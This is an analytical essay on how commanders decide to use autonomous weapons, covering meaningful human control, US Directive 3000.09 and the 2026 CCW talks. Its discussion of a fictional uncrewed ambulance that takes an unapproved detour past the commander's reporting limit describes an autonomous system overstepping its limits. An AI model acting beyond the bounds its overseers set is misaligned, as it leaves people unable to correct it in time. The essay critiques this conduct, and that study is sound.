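# Human factors and uncertainty in commanders' decisions about autonomous weapons

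## What a commander decides when an autonomous weapon is used

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The naval mine is an old and simple example. A crew lays it and leaves, and a passing ship sets it off. Later kinds combine software with radar, cameras or heat sensors, and some can fly for hours before they hit anything. With all of them, someone decides to use force before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will strike. That person is usually a commander, the officer who authorises the weapon's use and sets its mission and its limits on area, time and targets. The operator, who launches and watches the weapon and can sometimes stop it, is often someone else.

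Human factors is the study of how people perceive, judge and act when they work with machines, and how a machine's design helps or hinders them. For autonomous weapons, the practical problem is how well a commander can predict what the weapon will do in conditions that nobody fully knows. Diplomats and lawyers debate much the same problem under the term "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does.

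### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and advisory software

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, notes, but in most accepted definitions the weapon itself selects and attacks the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how this works in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors register such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound. A fuse or a computer compares the readings with a target profile, a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of one type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The technology can be simple or complex, and it need not include artificial intelligence.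 The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who will be nearby.

Mines fit this description. So do close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which defend tanks in a similar way. It also covers some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and an operator who can stop the attack supervises nearly all of these weapons. According to the ICRC, these limits are loosening as armies invest in offensive loitering munitions and swarms.

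A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, even if an autopilot flies it. The test in an older ICRC question-and-answer sheet is who selects the target and fires, and a remote operator does both with a piloted drone. Software that only steers, or that keeps a weapon locked on to a target someone has already picked, does not make the weapon autonomous.

Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. The ICRC leaves them out of its position paper and lists them separately from autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The distinction matters for evidence as much as for law. An officer weighing a program's recommendation can consider a particular target and refuse it, whereas an officer activating an autonomous weapon has no particular target to consider or refuse. Findings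 about officers using decision-support systems therefore do not automatically hold for those activating autonomous weapons.

Bode notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that operators usually approve the strikes of loitering munitions, but that the same munitions appear able to attack without approval. A person therefore also has to choose whether such a weapon will need approval to attack.

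### Why "the loop" misleads

Writers often classify weapons by the role a person plays in an attack. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only after that person approves the target, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after activation. These labels describe only the last moments before a strike.

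The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes a hypothetical case in which a drone detects a vehicle and sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left for the best shot, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone strikes without having received an answer, killing six noncombatants. An operator was nominally in the loop, but a developer had built a system that could treat the lack of an answer as permission, and a campaign planner had authorised its use in that place. An inquiry into the operator's control alone would miss the roles of the developer and the planner.

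The labels can mislead in the other direction too. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that is active for only ten minutes over empty sea, may produce a more predictable outcome than one whose tired operator must approve a target every few seconds. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the whole idea of the loop unhelpful. It argues that the early case for meaningful human control concerned the rules and processes by which people govern a weapon, and never required a person to fire each shot.

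### Developers, commanders and operators

Human control can be studied from a weapon's design through to the strike, rather than only at the last moment. Lena Trabucco, a research fellow at American University's law school and a visiting scholar at the US Naval War College, does this in a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, with one article each on developers, commanders and operators. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, her summary for Just Security, argues that control is a series of human judgements spread over the life of the system.

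Before a commander uses an autonomous weapon, its developers choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the training data, and design the operator's screen. Unrepresentative data can make the weapon systematically misidentify targets, and a poorly designed screen can overload the operator or bias the operator's decision. States party to Additional Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions must review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and Trabucco argues that they cannot do this for an AI-enabled weapon without examining these design choices.

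Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop an attack that is going wrong. Trabucco thinks they may have the least control of anyone, because the system can work faster than they can follow, long watches dull their attention, and they are prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Public debate, by contrast, tends to treat them as the final safeguard.

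Between the two stand the commanders, the subject of the second article. Put together from Trabucco's account and the ICRC's, the matters that a commander settles before launch are these:

- whether to use an autonomous weapon at all, when another weapon might do
- the type of target, and with it the profile that the sensors will match
- the area in which the weapon may attack
- how long it stays active, and how many strikes it may make
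- the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use weapons
- how much testing the system needs, and how much training the unit needs, before anyone uses it
- who maintains and monitors it, who oversees software updates, and whether a changed system needs a new legal review

Not every commander has all of these powers. The target profile may already be fixed and the testing finished, so that an officer in the field can only choose between using the weapon within tighter limits and not using it.

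Trabucco argues that limits set at this stage can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. A boundary that keeps the weapon away from a village prevents every mistake it could have made there, whereas an operator prevents only the mistakes they notice in time. But setting a good boundary depends on what the commander knows, and Trabucco concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how the surroundings will change. Testing cannot cover every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. The series identifies where commanders can exercise judgement, but only observation could show how well they do so.

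Trabucco argues that a commander must understand the risks of the particular weapon, with experts to explain them. The commander need not be able to write code, just as an officer is not expected to know the physics of a bomb. The ICRC requires more of users, who must understand what the sensors measure, how the target profile is defined, how weather and darkness affect performance, and how the system reacts to deception. It gives the example of guided bombs, which an officer cannot use sensibly against an enemy who jams satellite navigation without knowing whether they steer by satellite or by laser. An expert briefing could satisfy both positions in practice if it covers those points and the commander can act on it. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a study of the accountability principles in an international political declaration, describes the "appropriate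 care" expected of commanders in similar terms, as a deliberate decision in the particular case, informed by how the system functions, training on it, knowledge of the target and its surroundings, and the law.

### The legal duties, applied in advance

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Distinction means they may direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, but not at civilian objects or civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. Proportionality means they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution means they must do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

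An officer who orders a strike on a known building at a known hour can apply these duties to that specific strike. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can assess it. The commander must therefore be satisfied that these duties are met for every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes low.

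The ICRC's argument is careful, but the organisation wants a new treaty and acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins and whether several strikes by one weapon count as one attack or many.

The decision depends heavily on the kind of target. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and stays one while the weapon is in the air. A civilian lorry requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one triggered by the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers drive, which fleeing civilians may also be driving. It would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and allow others only against objects that are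 military by nature, and only where no civilians are present.

Precaution is also difficult because a commander can call off an attack only if there is a way to stop it. The ICRC wants operators to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where they cannot, it wants a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon once it no longer serves its purpose. It adds that the law may require the commander to choose a different weapon if that weapon would allow someone to intervene and is feasible to use.

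### US Directive 3000.09

American policy approaches the commander's role through the design of the weapon. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The current version defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted by Hammerton in *LAWS Need Laws*). The 2012 version had "a human operator" instead of "an operator", according to a Federation of American Scientists report at the time.

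The department's clause on judgement requires that both kinds of weapon "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...". Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, explains why the clause refers to judgement rather than control. American diplomats hold that "control" obscures the real issue, which they see as whether machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. The clause leaves open how much judgement is appropriate, and whether anybody must exercise it after launch.

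The directive requires a demanding review of autonomous weapons by senior officials, unless an exemption applies. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, corrected two common errors: the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. The revision kept the same approach. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements, but objected that officials could still waive some reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous.

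The directive is now due for replacement. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) until 3 September to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Earlier, in February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

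The memorandum also set off a dispute about definitions. Bondar and Mande (2026), in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that strikes the target, while target selection is moving to software that combines sensor data and directs many drones at once. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also worries that nobody agrees on what the term covers, but calls only for an update.

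Bondar and Mande have a point, since the existing definition depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But they overreach when they add that the directive would cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That would include programs that only recommend a target to an officer, and so erase the distinction between advice and attack. Their case also rests partly on a forecast that targeting software will "soon" work without a human in the loop. For a commander, the outcome affects whether the software that assigns targets at headquarters must pass the same senior review as the munitions it directs.

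### Two hours over a road

Suppose a commander is deciding whether to send a loitering munition over a road for two hours to attack military vehicles. Nobody can recall it after launch. Its sensors will compare passing traffic with a target profile, and it will dive into a matching vehicle without anyone's approval.

| | Known at launch | Unknown at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The profile, and recent intelligence on enemy movements | Which vehicle will match, and who will be inside it |
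| Place and time | The stretch of road and the two-hour limit | The spot and the minute of the strike |
| Traffic | The usual pattern for that road and hour | The base rate that day, meaning the share of vehicles that really are lawful targets |
| Surroundings | Houses, schools and crossings on the map | Who will be beside the vehicle, and whether civilians have begun to flee along the road |
| Weapon | Its results in tests, under the conditions of those tests | Its performance in that day's light and weather, against an enemy who may use decoys or jamming |

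A commander could resolve some of the unknowns with more effort. A reconnaissance flight can show what is on the road before launch, and the developer may have test results for dusk or rain that nobody has passed on. Other unknowns will remain, such as what a particular driver will do in an hour and a half. The system may also fail. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive lists human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure.

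On the ICRC's reading of the law, whether the attack is lawful depends largely on what "military vehicles" means in the order. If the profile describes a troop carrier, and the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles on that road to match it, the attack is indiscriminate. It is also indiscriminate if the commander does not know what else might trigger the weapon. The American clause on judgement would not by itself rule the mission out, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and the clause does not specify how much is enough.

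Because the weapon cannot be recalled, the commander has to meet the duty to call off a bad attack beforehand, by choosing the weapon and its limits. The commander can cut the two hours to twenty minutes, shorten the stretch of road, or restrict the target profile to tanks. Each change lowers the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle but also lets more enemy traffic through.

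## What makes human control meaningful: legal and philosophical accounts

Cutting the munition's time over the road from two hours to twenty minutes would make its strikes easier to predict. Whether that would also bring the munition under meaningful human control depends on what that phrase means, and people have disagreed about its meaning since a campaign group introduced it in 2013.

### From Article 36 to Geneva

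The group was Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, traces the phrase to a report of that year in which the group set three requirements. First, the operator and the people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why any specific object has been proposed as a target. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

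Trabucco doubts that these requirements form a distinct standard. The law of war already obliges attackers to gather information. Requiring an operator to authorise each strike removes the speed that makes armies want such weapons. Accountability comes after the attack, whereas Trabucco thinks that anything called control should change how the weapon behaves. She also argues that the law does not require human control as such, only that weapons and their users comply with the existing rules.

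Her point about speed is hard to rebut, but the other two are less secure. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it does not explicitly include the duty Article 36 wanted, which was to find out why a machine proposed one object rather than another. Accountability can affect a weapon's behaviour in advance, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to set tighter limits.

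Article 36 asked for meaningful control over "individual attacks", and which weapons meet that requirement depends on what counts as one attack. If every strike is a separate attack, no weapon that picks its own targets can meet it, however short its flight, but a carefully placed minefield might meet it if an attack is one activation plus all the strikes that follow.

The phrase soon reached Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. None of the principles uses the phrase "meaningful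 human control". The experts came closer to it in their 2023 report, where they accepted that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The ICRC quotes this line in a submission to the UN Secretary-General and adds that the principle should guide a treaty even if the treaty never uses the words "human control".

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, reports that by 2025 the experts had adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the older term, "control", and "context-appropriate" lets each government keep its own view of how much is enough. This flexibility helps negotiators, but an officer planning a mission needs a more definite standard, which several philosophers and lawyers have tried to supply.

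### Responding to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a much-discussed definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to close what Andreas Matthias had in 2004 called a responsibility gap. If a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it does, so it seems unfair to blame any of them. Robert Sparrow had applied this worry to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

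Their starting point is a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. A driver who brakes for a child, and who would have driven on had it been a paper bag, controls the braking in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines and set two conditions:

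- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, so one operating without supervision could satisfy both. Having an operator approve every strike could still fall short if the operator's screen never shows any reason to refuse.

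Tracking concerns what a weapon would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose a munition lawfully hits an enemy tank whose crew is inside and fighting. If it would also have hit the tank while the crew stood on the hull with their hands raised, it was not responding to the reasons that made the strike lawful, and the good result was partly luck.

A commander cannot observe any of this directly. Tests show how a weapon behaved in the situations the testers thought of, and the commander has to infer the rest. It is also unclear whose reasons count. For example, the commander wants a convoy stopped, the developer built the weapon to match a shape, and the law supplies reasons that neither may have considered. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to order such reasons for self-driving cars, from a driver's immediate intentions to the values of a whole society. Such an ordering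 does not settle which reason should take priority when they conflict.

Tracing guards against a different failure, in which responsibility exists only on paper. After an accident, an organisation can nearly always find somebody's signature on a form, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more than that. An officer who received no briefing on the weapon does not meet the condition, and neither does an engineer who never imagined its use near a village. If nobody in the chain meets it, the weapon was not under meaningful human control, even if it hit the right target.

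In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the international lawyer Jonathan Kwik offers something closer to a checklist, with five elements. Awareness covers how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. Weaponeering, a term from military targeting, means choosing and configuring a weapon to suit the target and the effect the commander wants. Context control means restricting the circumstances in which the weapon can act, for instance by area and time. Prediction means being able to foresee, with reasonable confidence, what the weapon will do under those restrictions. Accountability means that somebody answers for the outcome.

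An officer can check most of this before launch, which is an advantage over tracking. Prediction is the hardest of the five to secure. An officer may know the manual by heart, choose the right munition and confine it to two kilometres of road, and still have little idea what share of the vehicles that match its profile will be lawful targets. Kwik tells commanders what to attend to but sets no minimum for any of the five, so how good a prediction has to be remains a matter of judgement.

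### What control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks much of this disagreement comes from not first asking what people want control for. In *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), she finds five purposes in the debate: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. She argues that different purposes call for different institutional designs.

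The purposes of human control can conflict. If the aim is safety, people should be involved wherever they reduce errors, which may be during testing, and a slow operator who makes more mistakes than the machine should have a smaller role. If the aim is to respect the dignity of the person about to be killed, someone must consider that person before the strike, however low the machine's error rate. If the aim is democratic consent, citizens need a say in the force used in their name, which an officer in the field cannot provide.

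Davidovic's analysis explains why two people can watch the same weapon test and disagree about whether the weapon was under control. It is less useful to an officer with an hour to decide, because the officer cannot use it to judge a weapon until someone has chosen a purpose for human control.

### Command before control

Other writers doubt that control is the right standard for a commander. Officers seldom control their subordinates in detail. They give orders, set limits and answer for the results. Armies have long experience of judging whether officers have done this properly.

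Miller's *Command Responsibility* bases its definition of meaningful human control on the legal doctrine of the same name. Under the doctrine, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. For weapons, effective control would mean the power to set a weapon's limits or stop it, and the commander would have to know what a competent officer would find out about its likely behaviour. Courts and officers already understand these ideas, and the "should have known" standard prevents commanders from pleading ignorance if they skipped the briefing.

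One weakness of the comparison is that the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intentions. An officer who launches a munition is more like a gunner than like a general whose troops loot a town. The gunner is responsible for the shot itself, while the general is responsible only for failing to prevent or punish what others did. Applied literally, the model could therefore leave a commander with less responsibility for an autonomous weapon than for an ordinary gun.

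#### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directive used in hospitals. Patients use an advance care directive to record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Commanders would similarly decide beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what a system may do in given circumstances, and would take responsibility at that point.

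Devitt describes three situations in which watching in real time fails. A swarm contains too many machines for one person to follow, a cyber defence reacts too fast, and an uncrewed vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots does so little for so long that nobody could stay attentive. Devitt proposes using simulation to change the tempo. Commanders would rehearse the cyber defence in slow motion and the ocean voyage sped up, so that they have time to think about each decision without losing attention between them.

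Devitt holds commanders responsible only if they decided freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of the task, so a signature on the directive would not be enough. Staff who give a commander partial information to get a mission approved undermine the commander's responsibility for it. Capability includes reasoning about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and knowing what makes the system halt. Courts give more weight to a care directive when the patient had sustained conversations with doctors than when they spoke only once, and Devitt expects something similar to hold for commanders. The planning must also cover what a system will leave undone. One question is whether an autonomous vessel on a secret patrol should reveal its position to help a stranded boat full of its own country's citizens.

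Devitt acknowledges that medical research has mostly failed to link care directives to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few people can foresee all its turns. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a small set of functions and cannot change their minds about the agreement. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor or relative at a bedside can read the directive and see that it no longer fits, while nobody can notice this for the munition over the road if it cannot report back.

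The people affected also differ. A patient consents to risks to their own body. Devitt grants that commanders face less physical danger, but responds that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from taking part in something one believes to be wrong. The drivers on the road, however, have not consented to any risk.

#### Machines under mission command

Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" in a different sense. They build on mission command, a philosophy of Prussian origin that many Western armies profess. Commanders state the purpose of a mission, its limits and the risk they will accept, and leave subordinates to decide how to carry it out. A machine under meaningful human command would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. Devitt's directive specifies bounded actions in advance, whereas Hepworth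 and colleagues want the machine to work out its own actions, and even to split its task and delegate parts to other machines.

They have practical reasons for not requiring constant supervision. It needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and it slows down systems that armies buy for their speed. They would also rather extend the way armies already divide responsibility, through the chain of command, than invent a new arrangement.

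They illustrate the idea with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle used as an ambulance, not a weapon. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot get through, and the commander orders the vehicle to drive the casualty to surgery. It offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one, prioritizes concealment over speed, and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey, with a recommendation. Dust slows it down, adding 2 to 3%, and it continues. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's report fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour halfway through and approves it.

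Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance they may be right, since a good driver would have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded a limit while nobody could correct it, and approval came only afterwards. A munition behaving this way might lose contact, find no target inside its boundary and search a little further along the road. If it then killed people, later approval could not undo their deaths. Hepworth and colleagues also made up the story's outcome, so the story can explain the concept but gives no evidence that machines would use such freedom well.

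Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's decisions with constraints that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations a commander acts on. They do not try to predict what the machine will do, which they say "may not be possible under every circumstance". This puts them in deeper conflict with the legal accounts of Kwik and the ICRC, which treat a weapon whose behaviour the user cannot predict as the central case of a weapon out of control.

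#### A weapon as an extension of its user's will

A bolder argument holds that supervision is unnecessary even in principle. People are often responsible for things that happen long after they acted. Devitt gives the example of a gardener who feels responsible at harvest for what they planted six months earlier. The argument holds that a weapon extends its user's will across time in the same way, so if it does what the user intended, the strike is the user's own act, even if nobody was watching.

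This works only while the weapon's behaviour matches the user's intention. The officer wants to destroy military vehicles, but the munition searches for a certain outline and heat. If an armoured ambulance built on the chassis of a troop carrier drives past, the munition strikes it, although nobody intended that. The officer would still have to answer for the strike, but as someone who took a risk. Supervision is one way to catch such cases, and a user who gives it up has to show that they will be rare, which again depends on prediction.

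### The moral agency objection

All these accounts assume an officer who can weigh reasons and, if necessary, refuse. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) that the systems weaken this ability. They work too fast for deliberation, reduce people to patterns in data, and produce results that seem so authoritative that users find them hard to resist. People who work within such a system come to think in its terms. In her view, requiring human control then achieves little, because the human has already lost much of the ability to weigh reasons and refuse that made the control worth having.

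The objection applies most strongly to people working at screens, such as operators and users of decision-support systems. A commander who plans a mission the day before is under less pressure from the machine's speed, but Schwarz's point about categories still applies. After a morning spent choosing between target profiles, that commander may find it easier to think of the road as a set of matches and non-matches than as a place where people live.

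Devitt's slowed-down rehearsals are a partial answer because they give the commander time to deliberate. But Devitt also accepts Schwarz's premise. Discussing Kant, Devitt argues that commanders who are manipulated or fall into automation bias have abdicated their duty as moral agents. A simulator built by the weapon's developer and filled with the developer's scenarios could cause such manipulation or bias.

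One can also object that Schwarz's argument proves too much. Gunners have fired at map references for over a century, and once a minefield is laid, nobody has to make a moral judgement before a mine explodes. If distance and abstraction destroy moral agency, they did so long before artificial intelligence. Schwarz could reply that the new systems make an old problem worse. That may well be true, but it is partly an empirical claim, and philosophy alone cannot settle how much officers' judgement deteriorates or under which designs.

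Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats agency as distributed between people and machines. The machine influences which options an officer sees, so no officer decides independently of the machine that carries out the decision. A study of one person's control at one moment will therefore miss most of what matters about human agency.

Under this view, responsibility may be spread so thinly that nobody has any, or it may fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Devitt borrows the term and holds that soldiers in this position are not responsible for their decisions.

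Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because human decisions always precede a weapon's deployment. A chain of responsibility therefore always exists, they say, and an army can enforce it at the level of the whole unit. Human decisions do always precede deployment, but everyone in the chain could make a reasonable decision without understanding the weapon. Tracing requires that at least one of them understood enough to deserve the blame.

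### One road, several verdicts

The commander's mission could take two forms. In the wide version, the munition spends two hours over the road and attacks any military vehicle. In the narrow version, it spends twenty minutes there, its target profile is restricted to tanks, and a reconnaissance flight has just surveyed the road. Nobody can recall the munition in either version.

| Account | Wide mission | Narrow mission |
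|---|---|---|
| Article 36: control over individual attacks | Fails if each strike counts as an attack, because nobody has considered the particular vehicle | Fails for the same reason |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | Fails on tracking if the munition would hit an ambulance on a troop carrier's chassis. Tracing depends on the briefing | Comes closer, though the munition still cannot recognise a surrender |
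| Kwik: five elements | Fails on prediction, because traffic can change a good deal in two hours | Probably passes, if the commander knows how the weapon performed in similar conditions |
| Davidovic: purposes | Weak on safety, and no better on dignity | Better on safety, unchanged on dignity |
| Miller: command responsibility | Doubtful, since the commander should have known that civilian vehicles might match | Probably passes |
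| Devitt: advance control directive | Passes only if the commander has rehearsed a long list of eventualities | Passes more easily, since there is less to rehearse |
| Hepworth and colleagues: mission command | Hardly applies, because the munition matches a profile and cannot interpret intent | Hardly applies |
| Schwarz: moral agency | Fails | Fails, perhaps less badly |

Tighter limits help on most of these accounts, but they make little difference on the strict reading of Article 36 or on accounts concerned with dignity. Suppose that in the nineteenth minute a tank crew stops, climbs out and waves a white cloth, and the munition dives and kills them. Kwik or Miller could say that the commander foresaw a small risk of this, reduced it as far as was feasible and accepted the rest, as commanders do with artillery. On the other two accounts, the objection is that the crew died without anybody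 having decided that they should. Meeting that objection would take a person who could see the crew and stop the munition, not just better intelligence before launch.

In their account of mission command, Hepworth and colleagues call increased autonomy a necessary condition of meaningful command, because a simple machine cannot interpret its commander's intent. By their standard, a smarter munition that chooses its own methods would be better suited to command than one that only recognizes tanks. Yet a commander who needs to know what will happen on the road has good reason to prefer the simpler one.

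The accounts also differ on who is responsible if the target profile was wrong from the start. Under the tracing account, it may be a developer who understood the fault and kept quiet, or it may be nobody. Miller's model still focuses on the commander and what they should have asked.

### Weapons aimed at people

Governments have been arguing over some of the same points. In July 2026 the chair of the expert group circulated a draft report with elements for possible rules. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, specific measures to achieve them, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. These elements are close to Kwik's, and the draft does not require a person to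 approve each strike.

The ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted it to include the two limits on targets from its position paper. It proposed restoring a deleted clause that restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It also proposed prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile represents a person.

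The ICRC's main reason is legal. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of killing civilians or such soldiers. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police would use them even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

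The legal argument is strong for present sensors, because surrender and injury show in behaviour that a heat signature or an outline does not capture. It would weaken if machines learned to recognise surrender and injury reliably. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC also objects to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines at all, an argument that does not depend on technology and fits Davidovic's purpose of dignity. But dignity is an awkward justification for the proposed line, because a munition triggered by a tank rather than by the people inside would remain lawful even though it kills them.

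These rules would let the commander on the road use a target profile for tanks, if the other limits were strict enough, but not one for soldiers on foot.

### The November 2026 conference

According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the expert group adopted its report in September after the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, had to decide what to do next. The convention has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

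JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the push for a binding protocol. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a binding instrument, but JURIST describes those states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

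Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", which few of them could explain, and overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

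The states agreed that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating "an instrument" by consensus, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Schwarz, quoted by Løvold, called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life". On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on weapons aimed at people.

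Switzerland has a point, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument and not only to hold discussions. But the consensus rule that led to the removal of "negotiate" in one night will also apply to every clause on human control, and Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. For now, a commander's duties come from existing humanitarian law, other treaties the commander's state has joined, and that state's own policies, such as Directive 3000.09 in the United States.

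## How design and uncertainty affect judgement: human factors theory

Most accounts of control that an officer could apply to the munition over the road depend on predicting what it will do. Human factors researchers study why such predictions fail. Some reasons concern the battlefield and the machine, while others concern people, whose attention and trust depend on how a designer presents the machine to them.

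### Sources of uncertainty

A commander may be wrong about the surroundings, the enemy's deceptions, what the sensor can detect, or how the software behaves outside its test conditions. The commander may also not know how the system works. These uncertainties require different steps to reduce, and some will hardly shrink before launch.

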